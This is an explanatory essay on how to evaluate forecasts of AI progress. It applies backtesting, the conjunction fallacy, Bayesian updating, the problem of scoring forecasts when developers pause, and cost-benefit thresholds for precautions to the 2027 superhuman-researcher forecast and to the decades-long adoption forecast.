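One test is to run the model on past years. If the results are absurd, the model probably gets something wrong about how progress works, as titotal found with the original *AI 2027* model. A stricter test is to fit the model without the most recent data and check whether it predicts them. A forecast made in early 2025 from METR's seven-month doubling time would have failed this test, because time horizons grew much faster over the following year.

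A backcast is better at ruling out a forecast than at confirming one, because curves that diverge widely in the future can fit the same history. The AI Futures Project also warns against relying on METR's series alone, since it combines three benchmarks with different properties. And a backcast can't test what would happen after an AI could do research without people, because no such AI has existed.

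Outsiders seldom run these checks. Sarma and colleagues note that single teams or individuals produce most of the influential models, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them or search them for errors. Measurements also need outside scrutiny. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model.

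### Does each link have its own evidence?

A scenario links events so that each one makes the next seem natural. This makes the story more convincing, although each added event makes it less probable.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated the effect in a 1983 paper. In July 1982 they asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about events that might happen the following year. One group judged an outcome by itself, and another judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. They also put similar questions to university students.

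| Who answered | Event | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% |
| Forecasters | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% |
| Forecasters | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% |
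| Students | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |

In every pair, the longer description got the higher estimate. But the longer description cannot be more likely, because any year with both an invasion and a suspension is also a year with a suspension. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so the forecasters had not misread the shorter one as "a suspension without an invasion".

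Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause happens, and that this higher figure then raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 30% chance of leading to a suspension of diplomatic relations. The chance of both is 0.3%. If other causes add 0.5%, the chance of a suspension is 0.8%. Someone who vividly imagines the invasion overestimates the chance of both because they focus on the 30% and neglect the 1%.

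The theft of an AI's weights in *AI 2027* likewise makes the arms race that follows easier to imagine, but a forecast of both the theft and the race is less likely to come true than a forecast of the race alone.

A story in which a plan succeeds is also easier to imagine than one in which it fails, because success usually follows one path while failure can come from many unlikely causes. If ten independent obstacles each have a 7% chance of stopping a project, a reader who considers them one at a time may dismiss all ten, even though there is a 52% chance that at least one will stop it.

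Readers can test a forecast by writing out the links in its argument and asking what separate evidence supports each one. For instance, a study that shows AI speeding up coding cannot also count as evidence that AI has good research judgement.

However, multiplying the probabilities of the steps can make an outcome look too unlikely. Six steps with an 80% chance each give a combined probability of 26%, but if an independent second route to the same outcome has a 20% chance, the total is 41%. Steps may also succeed or fail together, because one advance can make several of them easier. Multiplying is therefore more useful for finding the least likely step than for estimating a final probability.

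### Scenarios as war games

The AI Futures Project compares *AI 2027* to a war game about an invasion of Taiwan. Nobody expects a real war to follow the game, but officers who have played it are better prepared and less easily surprised. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote the scenario because they knew of no good one that followed events through to the end.

Tversky and Kahneman accept much of this defence. They think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, and they object only to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AGI forecasts as they use military scenarios, to prepare for plausible, serious and demanding futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is.

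The defence is weaker for a single story with dates. Players of a war game can try other moves, and the organisers can run it again under different conditions. In exercises about AGI held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. *AI 2027* offers alternative endings but follows a single timetable for most of the story.

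According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept 2027 in its timetable after Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, partly because the scenario "would be annoying to change". That would hardly matter in a war game, but it misleads readers who take the date as the team's best estimate. titotal's *Slopworld*, a rival scenario written for a contest that the team ran, avoids this problem by stating that it is not a forecast.

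### Does the evidence fit this forecast better than its rivals?

An observation supports a forecast only if it was more likely under that forecast than under the alternatives. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the forecast is right})}{P(\text{evidence if it is wrong})}$$

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the fast view, that AI will soon take over AI research. Her odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. She then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the fast view is right as if it is wrong. Her odds triple to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

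| Starting probability | Evidence 1.5 times as likely under the fast view | 3 times as likely | 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 91% |

METR's study of Anthropic surprised both Kokotajlo and people who had expected slower progress. A result that surprises both sides can still be evidence for the view that progress will be fast. For example, if the result had a 4% chance under that view and a 1.3% chance under the slower ones, it was about three times as likely under the fast view.

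Several prominent forecasts in November 2026 relied on METR's study, so a reader should count that study only once. If she started at a probability of 20% and tripled her odds for each of three commentaries on it, as if they were separate findings, she would end up at 87%, instead of the 43% she would reach by tripling them once.

She should also include evidence that points the other way. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data that month and, on a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. If that result was twice as likely under the slower views, her estimate would fall from 43% back to 27%.

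All these ratios are judgements, and people on opposite sides would choose different ones. Forecasters can discipline their judgements by writing down what they expect before the evidence arrives, because afterwards they can easily believe that their view predicted almost anything.

### Would the opposite forecast pass?

People tend to demand more evidence for forecasts they dislike. A reader may reject automation in 2027 because nobody has observed AI doing research without people, yet accept a forecast that AI will spread slowly over 30 years, which nobody has observed with a technology this capable. Sarma and colleagues give their highest rating for robustness to trends in computing power and investment, which don't imply any particular date, and their lowest to both specific AGI dates and forecasts of AI's economic effects.

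titotal's standard from physics would exclude both fast and slow forecasts, but people would still have to make plans. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. If she ignores AI, she is acting as if AGI were far away. If she avoids every costly commitment, she is acting as if it could be near.

An appeal to extreme uncertainty doesn't settle what to do either. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, the chance of it arriving within 30 years would be only 3%. Giving even a little weight to what AI companies' staff expect implies a much higher figure.

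A forecast of sudden change should start with a lower probability than a forecast of gradual change, because next year usually resembles this one. Readers should then judge the evidence for both by the same standard, since requiring better data for the forecast of sudden change would penalise it twice for the same reason.

### An audit of the 2027 forecast

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

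The date is clear, and the milestone has a fairly concrete definition. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecast would still be hard to score, because no company will actually face that choice. Only the company's own staff could judge its preference, and two honest executives might disagree.

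The forecast relies more on data than the original scenario did. Several of its methods use about a year of evidence to forecast about a year ahead, which is within the team's own rule of thumb for extending trends. But much of that evidence comes from one company, which has kept the most informative parts private. The team also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought any errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

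The team's model underestimated recent progress. In August, it made November's estimated speed-up look very unlikely. That error is a reason to expect earlier dates, but it is also a reason to distrust the model, because missing by so much over three months leaves it little support for a date a year away.

The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher depends on fewer steps than the scenario in *AI 2027*, because such a researcher could arrive without an intelligence explosion, a theft or an arms race. AI has to keep speeding up research and match the best researchers' judgement. The evidence for the speed-up is fairly good, but the evidence on judgement is mixed, because AI has done well on research tasks whose answers testers could check and poorly on open-ended ones.

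METR's findings fit this forecast better than one in which AI makes no difference to research. But they fit about equally well with a forecast in which AI is an excellent assistant that doubles the pace of progress while people still choose the experiments. To tell that forecast from this one, outsiders would need evidence of AI choosing research directions that turned out well, without anyone picking out the good ones afterwards.

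The forecast therefore deserves a substantial probability, but the gap in the evidence on judgement makes it hard to justify calling the forecast more likely than not. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts it below 50%, but would be surprised if companies did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

### When developers pause

The forecast's condition creates a separate problem.

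| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027? | No substantial slowdown | Substantial slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Counts for the forecast | Counts for it, despite the slowdown |
| No | Counts against the forecast | No verdict |

Two of these cases can support the forecast, and only one can count against it. Everyone also needs to agree in advance on what "substantial" means. Otherwise, if the milestone has not arrived by December 2027, supporters could call Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks substantial, and critics could call it trivial.

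Pauses can also distort the score, because companies are most likely to pause when AI is advancing fastest. In a hypothetical set of 100 versions of 2027, the milestone would arrive in 70 if no company paused. Companies see the danger and pause in 80% of those 70, but in only 20% of the other 30. That leaves 38 versions without a pause, and the milestone arrives in 14 of them, or 37%. A forecaster who correctly said "70% if nobody intervenes" would look badly overconfident if judged only on the versions without a pause.

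The forecast itself could help bring about a pause. Sarma and colleagues describe how Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, became a target that the industry worked to meet. A warning can instead make the predicted outcome less likely. If the 2027 forecast persuaded companies to pause, nobody would learn whether it had been right.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating how long a pause must last to count as substantial and estimating how much each month of pause would delay the milestone. They can also publish an unconditional probability, which anyone can score regardless of what companies do.

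### An audit of the decades-long forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if its capabilities advance rapidly. The 2027 forecast implies much faster change, although both could come true if companies automated AI research and everyone else adopted the results slowly.

A forecast of "transformation" over "decades" is harder to score, because transformation has no agreed measure and the forecast can't be checked until those decades have passed. Narayanan and Kapoor's commitment about strong AGI by 2035 can be checked sooner, but it tests only whether AI becomes too capable for their framework.

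Sarma and colleagues doubt that interim evidence can settle how fast AI will spread. Slow productivity growth could mean that firms are getting little from AI, or it could be the first part of a *productivity J-curve*, in which firms spend years on training and reorganisation before their output rises.

The data behind the forecast are mostly historical. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across manufacturing took two to four decades to appear. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but opening an account is a much smaller change than redesigning a factory. Giving one comparison more weight than the other is an assumption, as is the choice of curve in forecasts of rapid automation.

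The view fits the history of electrification, but this is weak support because the argument was developed with that history in mind. The past three years are a fairer test, and the view fits them well. Individuals took up AI quickly, while few organisations reported large effects on output or employment.

The weakest assumption is that future AI will still need people to adapt to it, and that they will adapt as slowly as they have in the past. There is good evidence that organisations change slowly, but little evidence about how slowly they would change if AI could do much of the adapting itself.

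Present observations don't favour the decades-long forecast much over its main rival, because both imply small effects on employment in 2026. A better test would examine work that AI does reliably and can legally do alone. If firms were still reorganising that work slowly several years later, the decades-long forecast would have much more support.

Judged by the same standard as the 2027 forecast, the "decades" forecast has a better record so far, but it is harder to score and has an equally serious gap in its evidence, because nobody has shown that AI cannot speed up its own adoption. A reader who won't accept the 2027 forecast until AI is shown to have research judgement should not accept the "decades" forecast until that gap is filled.

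### Acting on a disputed forecast

How strong the evidence must be depends on what somebody proposes to do about it. A precaution is worth taking if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. If it costs *C*, and prevents a loss *L* in the event that the forecast is right, the forecast's probability *p* has to satisfy

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The table applies this rule to four precautions, with invented costs and losses in the same units.

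| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented if the forecast is right | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of new models | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Support schemes ready for displaced workers | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| A year-long pause in training the largest models | 15 | 50 | 30% |
| A permanent ban on training them | 40 | 50 | 80% |

A reader who gives the forecast a 20% chance of being right and one who gives it 43% would both fund the tests and the support schemes, and neither would support a ban. They would disagree only about the pause.

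The rule is easy to abuse. Assuming a loss 100 times as large lowers the threshold for the pause from 30% to 0.3%. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of argument can justify almost any amount of precaution. They also list easily overlooked harms of precaution, such as regulations that favour large companies over small ones and research that nobody does. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to defend the size of the loss as carefully as the probability.

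titotal and the AI Futures Project both advise people to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would be disastrous if they turned out to be wrong. titotal draws from this a warning against relying on short timelines, and the project draws from it a reason to prepare for them. The advice applies in both directions. Zvi rejects any plan that needs more time than a 2027 arrival would leave, and also any plan that assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

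Governments can wait for stronger evidence before taking some steps. Sarma and colleagues suggest basing security measures on what AI can demonstrably do, and basing help for workers on changes in employment. They propose reassessing long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against making any response automatic, because it is hard to know in advance what passing a threshold will mean.

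The time a precaution takes to prepare also matters. A company that could stop a training run within a day can wait for better evidence, as long as somebody is collecting it, but a government that needs two years to recruit and train independent testers has to begin while the forecast is still in dispute.
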